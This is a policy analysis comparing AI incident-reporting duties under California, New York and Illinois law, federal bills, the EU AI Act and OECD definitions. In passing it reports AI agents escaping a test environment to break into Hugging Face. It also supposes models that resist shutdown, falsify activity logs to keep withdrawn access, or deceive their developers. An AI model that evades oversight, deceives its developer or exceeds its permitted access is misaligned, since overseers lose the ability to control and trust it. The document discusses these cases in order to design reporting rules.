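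The main objection is that states would lose information. Neither the California nor the Illinois equivalence clause requires federal officials to pass reports on to the state. An emergency agency that hears of a dangerous model weeks later, or never, can do little to protect people from it. The public would also lose information, because California's yearly summary covers only incidents that its own Office has reviewed. If every large developer switched to federal reporting, the summary could be nearly empty in a year with several serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes incident reports as part of a "continuous feedback loop" between developers and regulators, and a designation could remove the reports from that loop in California.

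New York's copy requirement resolves most of this objection and adds little work, since the developer only has to send an existing document to one more address. It could also help the other states if DIGIT forwarded the copies to them. But California and Illinois would still depend on New York's choice to share, and it would be simpler for them to require copies themselves. California's Office might try to do that in a designating regulation, but a developer could object that the statute lets the Office designate rules and contains nothing about adding conditions, so an amendment would be safer.

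States would also come to rely on federal enforcement. Supporters can correctly point out that a breach of the federal rule is a breach of state law, so a state attorney general can still act if federal officials do not. But an attorney general in California or Illinois who never receives the federal report would struggle to notice that it was late or incomplete. And if the federal agency that wrote the rule told a developer that an event wasn't reportable, a state official would have a hard time persuading a court otherwise. In Illinois, employees could alert the state to some violations, because the act protects certain safety staff who disclose them, and those violations would include a breach of the designated federal rule.

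Some critics think even a federal rule that perfectly matched California's would be too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments, no emergency response mechanism and no requirement to reduce a catastrophic risk that a company has identified. This is a stronger argument against copying SB 53 into federal law than against equivalence clauses. A state that accepts an equally weak federal rule keeps the same standard, and the clauses also allow it to accept a stricter one. But the criticism makes the loss of reports more worrying, because a state that can't order a developer to fix a dangerous model depends more on learning about it early.

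## Which federal rules could qualify or override state law

An equivalence clause lets a state choose whether to accept a federal rule, but *preemption* removes that choice. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident. No state could accept that rule under its equivalence clause, because the longest state deadline is 15 days. If Congress also preempted state reporting laws, 30 days would become the only American deadline. A developer wouldn't need to declare anything to the states, and a state attorney general couldn't sue over a late report unless Congress allowed it. Neither the federal deadline nor preemption would change EU law, so the developer would still report to the AI Office.

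Congress had passed none of the bills below by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed proposal in June 2026. According to the legal research institute LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Their 269-page discussion draft also covers workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity, but its frontier model rules are the most important part for many AI companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

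The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as the draft is called, borrows the states' term "critical safety incident" but gives it three categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration;
- "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures";
- loss of control of the model.

None of these categories requires an injury. The second could be very large, because users regularly bypass the safeguards on popular chatbots, and each success is arguably a failure of risk mitigation. The draft has no separate category for deception or for a catastrophe that has already happened, although many such events would also involve a failed safeguard.

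A developer would have to report an incident to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to notify law enforcement within 24 hours. The duty would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so some start-ups that must report to the states would have no federal duty.

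The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would let them regulate activities that occur once a model is deployed. A state could therefore argue that it may still require a report when a public chatbot escapes its developer's control, though not when a model in training does. The sponsors seem to have wanted broader preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office describing the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft. The draft doesn't distinguish that term from preemption.

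Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. The page listed no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' four categories of critical safety incident, but it counts weight breaches and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It keeps the states' requirement that deception materially increase catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report the theft of its weights by a foreign intelligence service, or a model that resisted shutdown for two days. Under state law, neither event is reportable unless someone is injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, since its agents escaped their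 test environment. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have disputed that.

Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The 24-hour notice to law enforcement would remain. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so a report filed ten days late could cost the developer $10 million. Small frontier developers would also face this penalty, whereas the state acts penalise only large ones.

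In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, are negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so it was unclear whether the bill would override state rules on incident reporting.

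The most recent House proposal would leave stronger state laws in place. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reporting, safety frameworks and greater transparency. In the announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, supports leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer says the bill's text is forthcoming and asks experts for comments.

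| Proposal | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Effect on state reporting laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Critical safety incident: weight breach, failed risk mitigation or loss of control | 15 days from discovery | Director of CAISI | Displaced for three years where they regulate model development | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident: weight breach, catastrophe, loss of control or deception | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Barred if they impose "new substantive obligations", with no end date | Introduced 23 July 2026; sent to committee |
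| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Same | Same | Reportedly overridden | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on the bill text | Same | Same | Kept where they are stronger | Outline, 19 November 2026 |

Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has a single Republican sponsor. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page.

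Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Jacobs, called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to advance AI legislation urgently (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But Obernolte and Jacobs support opposite approaches to state law, so their agreement that Congress should act doesn't settle which bill it should pass.

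### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act has both been introduced as a bill and addressed preemption in detail. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers state laws older than the federal act. California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, so the state's lawyers could argue that it isn't new. The sponsors clearly intended to cover existing laws, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, and all three had already been enacted. But a court would start with the text of the act, and a sponsor's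 summary might not persuade it to ignore a word. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

"New" might also mean "additional to the federal duties". On that reading, a state could perhaps keep a reporting law that developers satisfy by following the federal rule, which is roughly how an equivalence clause works. New York's requirement to send copies of federal reports would be harder to defend because it adds a duty, however small.

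Section 9 also bars states from requiring more kinds of report than the bill would. Its list of barred reports includes those of a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which the bill's own definition of a critical safety incident does not cover. If a model's main safeguard against helping with biological weapons failed for a week and nothing else happened, the developer would probably have no duty to tell the Commerce Department, and no state could impose one. The June draft would have made that failure reportable, but the sponsors dropped it from the federal duty and then included it in the list of reports that states may not require.

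Preemption could also leave a gap in reporting at the start, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, but section 9 contains no matching delay. For up to six months, developers might owe the states no ordinary incident reports and have no federal channel for filing them. The 24-hour notice to law enforcement would still work, because it doesn't depend on the channel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June about enacting preemption before the federal rules meant to replace state law exist. For incident reporting, Congress could easily close the gap by starting preemption on the day the channel opens.

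States would keep some access to reports because their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal ones. The attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the federal rule, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority. The opt-in is better for states than the equivalence clauses in California and Illinois, which don't guarantee them a copy. But California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT office would depend on their attorneys general to pass the reports on. The opt-in also relies on procedures that the Under Secretary "may" adopt, so a slow or unwilling official could delay it.

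Section 9 would leave in place state laws that don't target AI developers and, within certain limits, state laws on consumer protection, privacy and the protection of minors. A developer that lost customers' personal data, for example, would still have to follow New York's data-breach law.

Under the bill, developers would report more events to fewer offices. In the earlier example of a theft that injured one person, the developer would file ordinary reports with the Commerce Department and the AI Office, instead of with five offices as it does now. If the theft had injured nobody, the developer would still have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

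### Executive orders and the voluntary framework

President Trump's December 2025 executive order sought to curb state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

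The order did not stop California from applying SB 53 or New York from preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. A successful lawsuit against one of these acts would have a different result from any of the bills, because the court would remove the state's reporting duty but could not create a federal duty to replace it.

A second order, issued in June 2026, is more relevant to equivalence. It set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A state could in principle designate a voluntary framework, because the state clauses accept federal guidance documents.

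However, this framework seems to cover the wrong stage. Officials examine a model before its release, while incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, often months after release. Unless the framework also asks developers to report critical safety incidents, a state has nothing in it to compare with its own reporting requirement. Early access to a model may make a catastrophe less likely, but officials would still need to be notified if someone stole the model's weights.

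Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. California and New York would have to designate the framework by regulation, and the public could hardly comment on whether it was "substantially equivalent" to state law without seeing it. Illinois would have to identify it on a public website. Even if state officials received a confidential copy, a court would struggle to enforce the framework against a developer without revealing its terms.

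The White House task force's October instruction, which Hoefer described, is a slightly better candidate because it concerns incidents. An instruction to disclose them "immediately" would satisfy any state's deadline, but to qualify it would need to be a law, regulation or guidance document and define incidents at least as broadly as the states do. An official is designing a disclosure process that could eventually meet both conditions.

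### Whether any candidate meets the state conditions

The table shows whether each candidate federal rule meets the conditions in the state clauses, assuming Congress enacts the bills as drafted and ignoring preemption for now.

| Candidate | Incident reporting at least substantially equivalent? | Intended to address catastrophic risk? | Independent audits, for Illinois | Which states could designate it? |
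|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Arguably for California; no for New York and Illinois, because of the 15-day deadline | Yes | Probably | Perhaps California |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Unclear | California and New York; Illinois uncertain |
| Senate draft | Unknown | Yes, according to reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on the bill text | Probably | Depends on the bill text | Unknown |
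| June 2026 voluntary framework | No known duty to report incidents | Possibly | None known | None at present |
| October 2026 task force instruction | Fast enough, but the definition is unknown | Unknown | None known | None at present |

Whether the June draft would be designated is a close call even in California. Its deadline matches California's, and its categories are broader in most respects. But it might not cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that reveals a much greater risk of catastrophe without defeating any safeguard. It also exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which must report in California if they train a frontier model. California's Office could reasonably refuse to designate the draft for either reason.

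The FRONTIER Act would be a strong candidate for equivalence in California and New York. It covers all four of the states' incident categories, widens two of them, and matches the shortest state deadline for ordinary reports.

Illinois's law is harder to satisfy because of its audit condition. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual independent audit of whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. That framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the auditor wouldn't necessarily check whether the developer reported them. The bill also differs from Illinois's law in defining a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year but spent $700 million on AI development over those 36 months would count as a large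 developer in Illinois but be exempt from the federal audit. The June draft comes closer to meeting the audit condition because its auditors would check compliance with the section that contains the reporting duty.

If section 9 preempts state law as its sponsors intend, the states will have no reporting duty left for a developer to replace, and designation will be pointless. The bill that best fits the equivalence clauses is therefore also the most likely to make them unnecessary. The clauses would matter much more under a law like the SAFE AI Act, because federal and state duties would both apply.

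### SB 53's terms as the national standard

The FRONTIER Act takes most of its vocabulary from SB 53, so Congress is already considering a version of California's law as the national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

The three states share a definition, so the patchwork is mild for now, but other states could choose different ones. Under a single federal law, one agency could also explain what "loss of control" means nationwide. If that law used SB 53's terms, developers would have to change little, because they have already written their internal procedures around those terms.

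Critics worry that Congress would set an upper limit on safety rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, objected to giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones and asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. On incident definitions alone, the FRONTIER Act would improve on state law, because it covers thefts and losses of control before anyone is hurt. The objection is stronger against section 9, which is broad enough to prevent states from covering anything Congress had missed.

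Congress is likely to miss things when it defines an AI incident. Within two months of releasing their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan had replaced its three categories with four, removed failed safeguards and shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. These changes were sensible given how difficult the drafting is, but they suggest that nobody has yet found a definition worth making permanent. If Congress had enacted SB 53's definition with broad preemption at the start of 2026, California could not have widened it after the Hugging Face breach, even though both the law's author and OpenAI wanted it strengthened.

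The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary little power to correct such mistakes. The Under Secretary could require more information in each report but could not add a category of incident, and could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model above 10^26 operations but not lower it. The limit on the threshold seems backwards, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which may be a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary raised it, developers would have no duty at all to report incidents involving some models that the states cover.

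Congress could take years to correct the law. Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which merely lets companies share threat information without antitrust liability. States aren't necessarily quick either, and California would need a new statute to change its definition. But when several states can legislate, one can try an improvement without waiting for the rest.

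Congress could partly address this objection by letting the Under Secretary add incident categories after public comment, or by restoring the June draft's three-year limit on preemption. The limit would force Congress to revisit the definition or return the subject to the states. It would also give developers less certainty, since they might have to rebuild their state reporting procedures in the fourth year.

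A federal floor with the FRONTIER Act's definition seems better for safety than the same definition with section 9. California and New York could designate the federal rule as equivalent, and a developer could then meet all three duties with one federal report and a copy for New York. But this arrangement would last only while the definitions stayed close. If California later made failed safeguards reportable and the federal law did not, the federal rule would probably stop being equivalent, and developers would have to file separately in California again.

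## Accepting compliance with another country's rules

The three states' equivalence clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to the European AI Office, however complete, satisfies none of them. Even if Congress passed a reporting rule and all three states accepted it, a developer would still have to report separately to the European office.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act makes no exception for an incident that a provider has already reported to another government, and the Code of Practice doesn't add one. A developer that has reported an incident in the United States therefore still has to report it in the EU, though it can reuse the text of its American report. Article 73 narrows the reporting duty for some providers of high-risk systems, but only if they already report under equivalent EU rules, such as those on medical devices.

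### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given legal effect to a developer's commitments under EU law. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It was separate from SB 315, which became the state's reporting law.

The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", which start at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would get this protection if it:

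- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a transparency report when it released the model.

Under Section 10(b), a developer that has produced a protocol in a manner "substantially similar" to the bill's would count as complying with these conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Article 56 covers codes of practice, so signing the safety chapter of the EU Code would presumably be enough. The developer could instead make an agreement with a federal agency that lets the agency study and evaluate the developer's models and release information about the agency's evaluations of public models.

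The EU route would therefore replace the requirement to publish two documents, which is a condition for protection from lawsuits. It would not replace incident reporting, because the bill doesn't require it.

The shortcut is also loosely drafted. It treats the developer as having complied with all of subsection (a), including the condition about recklessness. Under a literal reading, a developer that had signed the Code might keep its protection even for harm it caused recklessly. Cunningham probably didn't intend that, since a developer can sign a safety code and still act recklessly, but the official synopsis is no clearer than the bill. A more serious problem is that the developer only has to *agree* to be bound, so a signatory that then missed every deadline in the Code would still meet that requirement. The clauses in the three enacted laws avoid this because they protect a developer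 only to the extent that it meets the federal rule.

BillTrack50 (2026) shows that the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May and lists no later action. In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because its liability standard was so weak.

OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, but in May its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators that the company did not support the liability shield. According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), she said OpenAI had backed the bill because it offered a path to harmonisation with emerging national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which has no provision for accepting compliance with European rules. No other state bill appears to have one either.

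### OpenAI's proposal to California

OpenAI had made a much broader request the year before. In the company's letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements once they signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter made no exception for incident reporting, so a developer that had signed could have had a serious incident without having to report it to California.

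Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that national bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that depend on sensitive information or national security expertise. The second argument is reasonable for model evaluations but has little bearing on incident reports, which a state only has to receive and read.

OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that large firms can absorb the costs of state rules but early-stage teams often cannot. However, a start-up with no European customers has little reason to sign the Code, so recognising it would mainly have helped large companies. This is perhaps why OpenAI separately asked California to exempt smaller developers.

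*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a detailed response by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. In harmonisation, governments align their definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers. Substitution means that complying with one government's framework automatically counts as complying with another's. The post argues that OpenAI wanted substitution based on a voluntary code. It attributes some wording to the letter that isn't there, but it describes the request fairly. It slightly overstates the distinction, though, because California's federal clause is also a form of substitution, yet preserves enforcement by making any breach of the federal rule a breach of state law. OpenAI's proposal had no such provision.

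Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter, and its equivalence clause covers only federal rules. A federal testing agreement like the one Lehane described would qualify only if it also required incident reports.

A state that accepts foreign rules wholesale gives up much of the benefit of improving its own. OpenAI has since asked California for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch events such as break-ins, and for stronger cybersecurity rules. It did so after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If California had accepted the 2025 proposal, these additions would have bound only developers that had neither signed the Code nor made a federal agreement, and OpenAI itself would have been exempt.

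### Why EU rules are harder to accept than federal ones

The main argument for accepting EU reports is that the EU rules cover more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU law applies to more models than any of the state laws and covers a broader range of risks and harms. Freshfields and Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, also call the EU's definition of a reportable incident much broader than California's, but both compare SB 53 with the duty for high-risk systems, not with Article 55.

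If California accepted EU serious incident reports in place of its own, it could miss some critical safety incidents. Although the EU definition is broader, it excludes deception that has harmed nobody and some injuries that would count in California but are too minor to count in the EU.

Another difficulty is that Article 55 doesn't specify where the harm must occur. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it need not tell the AI Office about an accident confined to California. Even if that argument is wrong, the AI Office has less reason than a US federal agency to pursue such a case.

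A report sent only to the EU's AI Office also does not help a US emergency agency unless the Office passes it on, which it has no general duty to do.

Enforcement would also be awkward. If California copied its federal clause and replaced "federal" with "European", its attorney general would have to persuade a California court that a company had broken EU law or a voluntary code. The best evidence might be in the AI Office's confidential files. The court might also have to decide what a "serious cybersecurity breach" is before any European court had done so. If the AI Office had accepted that the research exemption excused a developer from reporting, California would struggle to argue that the developer had violated the EU rule.

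Leaving enforcement to the EU would avoid these problems, but the AI Office, which isn't accountable to anyone in California, would decide whether to punish a company for hiding an accident there.

### What a working clause would need

The state could avoid many of these difficulties by accepting a foreign report instead of a foreign rule. It would keep its own reporting duty, incident definition and deadline, and a developer could meet the duty by sending the state a copy of the report it had sent to Brussels. To enforce the duty, the attorney general would have to show only that a critical safety incident had occurred and that the state had not received an adequate report in time, both of which are questions of state law.

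A clause of this kind would need six things:

- a coverage test for each event, so that an EU report counts only if it describes the facts that make the event reportable under state law;
- a copy for the state at the same time as the EU filing, as the New York State Senate requires for federal reports, followed by copies of the later updates;
- a short cover note explaining why the event is a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use, since the EU report need not cover either point in those terms;
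- the state's own deadline, along with its 24-hour emergency notice;
- an ordinary state report for any event that the EU rules miss;
- confidentiality for the whole copy.

The last item would probably require new wording. California's public-records exemption, as CounselStack reproduces it, covers a "report of a critical safety incident". A developer might worry that this phrase does not fully cover a copy of an EU "serious incident" report, which includes a full chain of events and later a root cause analysis. Article 78 of the AI Act should not stop the developer from sending the copy, because it restricts what officials do with information they receive, not what a company does with its own report.

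The deadline matters most in New York and Illinois because both require reports within 72 hours, and the Code sets a shorter limit only for disrupted infrastructure. A developer that reported a death to the AI Office on the tenth day and sent New York a copy the same day would be about a week late in New York. CSIS gives the usual Illinois deadline as 15 days, which would make the EU's limits look compatible, but the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed allows 72 hours.

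This clause would save developers little work, since a state report is about a page long and they would still have to write the cover note. The states would gain more, because they would receive a root cause analysis and regular updates, neither of which their own laws require. A common report format, such as the one the OECD has developed, would make the copies easier to compare.

### Testing the clause on two events

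Suppose a California utility uses a frontier model to run part of its grid, and the model's faulty commands destroy several large transformers. Replacing them will take two years and cost $200 million, but nobody is injured. The developer has signed the Code, so it must report to the AI Office within two days, assuming that the EU duty extends to an outage in California. It doesn't have to report to any of the three states, because the damage is below $1 billion and there are no injuries.

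The clause has no effect here because the developer has no state duty that the EU report could satisfy. California's emergency office would learn of the blackout from the utility, but perhaps not of the model's part in it. The state could fix this by requiring developers to send it a copy of every incident report they submit to the AI Office. This would add a duty rather than relieve one, but developers would only have to forward a document they had already written. Under such a rule, California would have received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, even though state officials concluded that the breach did not meet the state's threshold.

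Now suppose that the model also kept going despite the utility's commands to stop, and that the blackout killed a patient by cutting power to a ventilator. This is probably a loss of control causing death, which all three states require developers to report. The EU report is due within two days of the developer learning of its model's involvement, so copies sent with it would normally meet even the 72-hour deadlines. One report and one cover note would be enough for all five offices, which is what the clause is meant to achieve.

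Deception during internal use gives the opposite result. Suppose that, outside any test, an unreleased model falsifies its activity logs for three weeks to keep access that its developer had withdrawn. The model is skilled enough at hacking that the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this in all three states. It probably does not have to report it to the EU, because there is no listed harm or clear cybersecurity breach, and the research exemption might apply anyway.

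Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a signatory would not have had to report to California either. Under a clause with a coverage test, the developer would still have to report to the state as it does now, because there is no EU report to copy. It could also send the AI Office a voluntary report and give the states copies, provided the copies arrived on time.

The Code has no category for deception, so a state also could not simply designate it as a whole under a substantial equivalence test.

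### Whether the EU could accept American reports

*Mutual recognition*, in which each government accepts compliance with the other's rules, would require a similar concession from the EU. The duty to report to the AI Office is in the Act itself, so EU legislators would have to amend Article 55; the Commission could not make the change by revising the Code. The EU would get little in return, because a state report need not identify causes or corrective measures. The AI Office would receive a short report instead of a detailed one.

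Under a 1998 agreement, the EU and the United States each accept certain product tests by laboratories in the other's territory, and since 2017 they have relied on each other's inspections of drug factories. The American laboratories test products against European requirements, so the EU accepts their work without accepting American standards. Article 39 of the AI Act allows similar agreements for bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. No such agreement appears to exist for AI incident reports.

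American states are poorly placed to negotiate an agreement with the EU to accept each other's incident reports. The US Constitution forbids states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. Courts don't apply this ban to every arrangement. In 2020, for example, a federal court upheld California's agreement to link its carbon market with Quebec's. Still, a state would face less legal risk if it accepted EU reports through its own statute and asked for nothing in return.

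If Congress created a federal reporting duty, the federal government would be a more natural partner for the EU than the states. The FRONTIER Act's definition is also closer to the Code's than the states' is. Both the Act and the Code would arguably cover the theft of model weights even when nobody has been hurt, so a report to the Commerce Department could at least describe the same event as a report to the AI Office.

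## Writing OECD terms into statutes

Governments could accept each other's incident reports more easily if their laws used the same terms to describe incidents. The best-developed shared terms come from the OECD, whose 38 members include the United States and most EU countries. These terms are not binding, so they affect reporting only if legislators or regulators copy them.

### The five definitions

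*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines five terms for events, distinguished by whether harm has happened and how severe it is or could be.

An *AI incident* is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can come from the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems, and it must be of one of these kinds:

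- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *serious AI incident* requires a more severe form of each harm: a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI disaster* is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

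The other two terms cover harm that has not happened. An *AI hazard* could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster. For example, when a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, the event is a serious AI incident if the patient dies and a serious AI hazard if a nurse catches the error in time.

Perset and Aranda's explanatory notes make the terms very broad. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. Hate speech and misinformation can count as breaches of fundamental rights. If training a model on proprietary material infringes copyright, the training can be an AI incident before anyone uses the model.

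The notes leave each jurisdiction to decide how much harm is "serious", which is the hardest part of any reporting rule. Perset and Aranda call all five definitions drafts, although the OECD repeated the definitions of incident and hazard almost word for word a year later.

### The common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD added a standard set of questions for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three of the four resources. They chose the other 19 to add details they thought a report would need.

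Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. The table shows how a developer might complete them for a robot arm that fails to stop on command and breaks a worker's finger.

| Mandatory criterion | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Robot arm ignores stop command and injures worker |
| Description | An account of what happened, in free text |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause (other options include contributing factor, failure to act and human error) |
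| Who is submitting the report | An employee of the developer, with role and email address |
| Supporting material | Activity logs and photographs |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident (other options include hazard, serious hazard and disaster) |
| Type of harm | Physical |

The optional criteria include the number of people affected, the industry, the system's level of autonomy, any interaction between several AI systems, and steps to reproduce the incident. The date, the country and the name of the system are also optional. Leaving these three optional suits a form that anyone can submit, since a bystander may not know which model was running, but a regulator would want all three from a developer. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory.

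Even a complete report under the framework would need additions to satisfy the three state laws. The framework has no specific field for why the event meets a legal definition or whether it involved internal use. It also has no field for when the developer learned of the incident, which an official would need to check a deadline. These omissions are understandable because Perset and colleagues designed the framework to complement national reporting rules.

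The OECD's policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as active and non-binding. The OECD does not appear to have revised the framework as of early December 2026, and no government appears to have adopted it as an official form.

### Comparing the OECD terms with the EU and state definitions

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident closely resembles the EU's definition of a serious incident because the OECD borrowed from the EU. Perset and Aranda write that their definition aligns with the one in the AI Act, and they reproduce the version the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. An OECD committee approved their paper the next day. So when the Commission aligns its guidance with the OECD, it partly aligns it with the EU's own law.

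| Harm | OECD serious AI incident | EU serious incident | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A death or serious harm | The same | A death or any bodily injury after a weight breach or loss of control; over 50 dead or seriously injured in a catastrophe |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of management *and* operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of management *or* operation | Not listed |
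| Rights | Serious violation or breach, including of labour and intellectual property rights | Any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not listed |
| Property | Serious harm, including financial loss | Serious harm | Over $1 billion in damage, in a catastrophe |
| Communities | Serious harm | Not listed | Not listed |
| Environment | Serious harm | Serious harm | Not listed |

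EU legislators could adopt the OECD wording on health and the environment with almost no effect. The infrastructure wording differs by one word that could matter, because the OECD definition uses "management and operation" where the EU definition uses "management or operation". If an AI failure permanently destroyed a water company's billing and planning records while the water kept flowing, it would disrupt the company's management but perhaps not its operation. Disrupting management alone would not meet a literal reading of the OECD definition.

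Unlike the Act, the OECD definition counts a violation of rights only if it is serious. The Commission's draft guidance removes most of this difference by limiting reports to large-scale infringements. The OECD's references to labour and intellectual property broaden its definition less than they seem to, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects fair working conditions and intellectual property.

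The difference over property is larger. If an AI trading system lost a pension fund $50 million, the financial loss could count as a serious AI incident under the OECD terms. Under the Commission's draft, the test is mainly whether an owner can still use the damaged item, which hardly applies to money.

The OECD terms also cover more ways of causing harm than the Act does. They include intentional misuse, so if a criminal uses a chatbot to extort money from thousands of people, the event is an AI incident even if the chatbot worked as designed. The Act requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system, which is harder to show in such a case.

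The state laws have much less in common with the OECD's terms. A critical safety incident can fall under almost any of the OECD's severity labels. Dangerous deception of a developer would usually count as a serious hazard, a broken finger as an incident, a death as a serious incident, and a catastrophe perhaps as a disaster.

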